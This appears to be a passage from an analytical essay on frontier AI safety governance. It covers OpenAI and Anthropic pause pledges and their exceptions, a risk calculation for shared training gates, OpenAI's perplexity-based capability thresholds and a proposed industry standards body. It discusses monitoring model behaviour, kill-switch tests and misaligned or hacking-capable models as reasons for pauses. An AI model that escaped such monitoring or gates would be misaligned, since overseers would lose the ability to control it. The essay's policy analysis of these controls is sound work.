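Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over OpenAI's corporate structure, focuses on the earlier restart in July, when OpenAI resumed work with the same models after only partial repairs. It argues that OpenAI's nonprofit must answer for such safety decisions because they are the one area where it kept full control, under commitments that state attorneys general secured. Whatever the legal merits of that argument, people under pressure to make up lost time are poorly placed to judge whether a repair is complete,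 so a record should name who approved a restart as clearly as who approved the start.

Anthropic initially maintained in August that its guardrails prevent the misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On August 31, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

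By then Anthropic had rolled back its pledge to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic made the change in its February update to the Responsible Scaling Policy and no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

A pledge with that exception applies when pausing is easy but lapses in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. In Anthropic's defence, a company that expects to break a promise does better to withdraw it openly. Anthropic also postponed a pre-training run in November with no such pledge in force, though its management could have chosen otherwise.

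OpenAI has had its own exception since 2025. AiNews quotes a clause that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also have to disclose the adjustment, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the industry's. These conditions would suit a waiver in a run record quite well, although OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

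### Do gates hold if rivals don't share them?

Suppose three developers are each about to start a run with a 1% chance of a serious accident, and a two-week hold would cut each run's risk to 0.2%. If nobody waits, the combined risk is about 3%. If one developer waits, it alone loses two weeks, and the combined risk falls only to 2.2%. If all three wait, the combined risk falls to 0.6%, and none of them falls behind the others.

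This is a good argument for common rules but a weaker one for having no gate. The developer that waits when others don't still cuts the risk of its own accident by four-fifths, and it would be the one facing investigators and lawsuits after an accident. The argument is stronger for dangers that don't depend on who builds the system first.

In September, OpenAI called for shared standards, including for when development should slow or stop. On November 30, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence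 to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is the number *e* raised to the power of the loss (if the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual). The example run's forecast loss of 1.83 gives

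e^1.83 = 6.2

so the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among six equally likely ones. A lower number means a better model. Perplexity suits a gate in one respect, because small runs predict it well and a developer can therefore estimate it before committing the hardware.

Perplexity is much less suitable as a measure of danger. The example run's hacking score can rise throughout RL training while its perplexity stays the same. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom, which cites TechCrunch. He also accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories.

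One reason is that developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose a rival's model predicts text equally well, but its tokens average five characters and the example model's average four. Each of the rival's predictions covers a quarter more text, so its loss per token is a quarter higher and its perplexity is almost 10. Scoring every model per character on the same text would fix this problem but not the one with RL. OpenAI proposes combining perplexity with other evaluations, and assessments of RL runs would have to rely mostly on those.

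Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. No scheduler could enforce the proposal without those answers.

A planned industry body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, might supply some of them. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

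ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes a proposed body that would mainly set practical benchmarks for safety commitments the three companies have already made publicly. It would also help developers test advanced models before commercial release, and the companies were considering whether it should assess models itself. Supporters can argue that the body would have expertise the government lacks, since people in the industry doubt that CAISI has enough technical staff and money to examine the most complex systems.

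Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. But FINRA answers to a federal agency, and most brokers who deal with the public have to join. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies first wanted federal oversight too, then planned a body without it. Such a body could expel a member that ignored a failed kill-switch test, but it couldn't stop the training run. It would also have no authority over a developer that never joined.

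Meta may well stay outside. According to ETV Bharat, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. It is reasonable to worry about three market leaders writing rules for everyone else, and his approach avoids that. But it doesn't protect Hugging Face, which wasn't OpenAI's customer in the July test and had no say in how OpenAI ran it.

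The companies could start with a rule that needs no agreed measure of intelligence, such as a ban on live internet access for agents in frontier RL training. OpenAI already follows this ban, an assessor can check compliance, and a scheduler can reject any job whose listed connections violate it.
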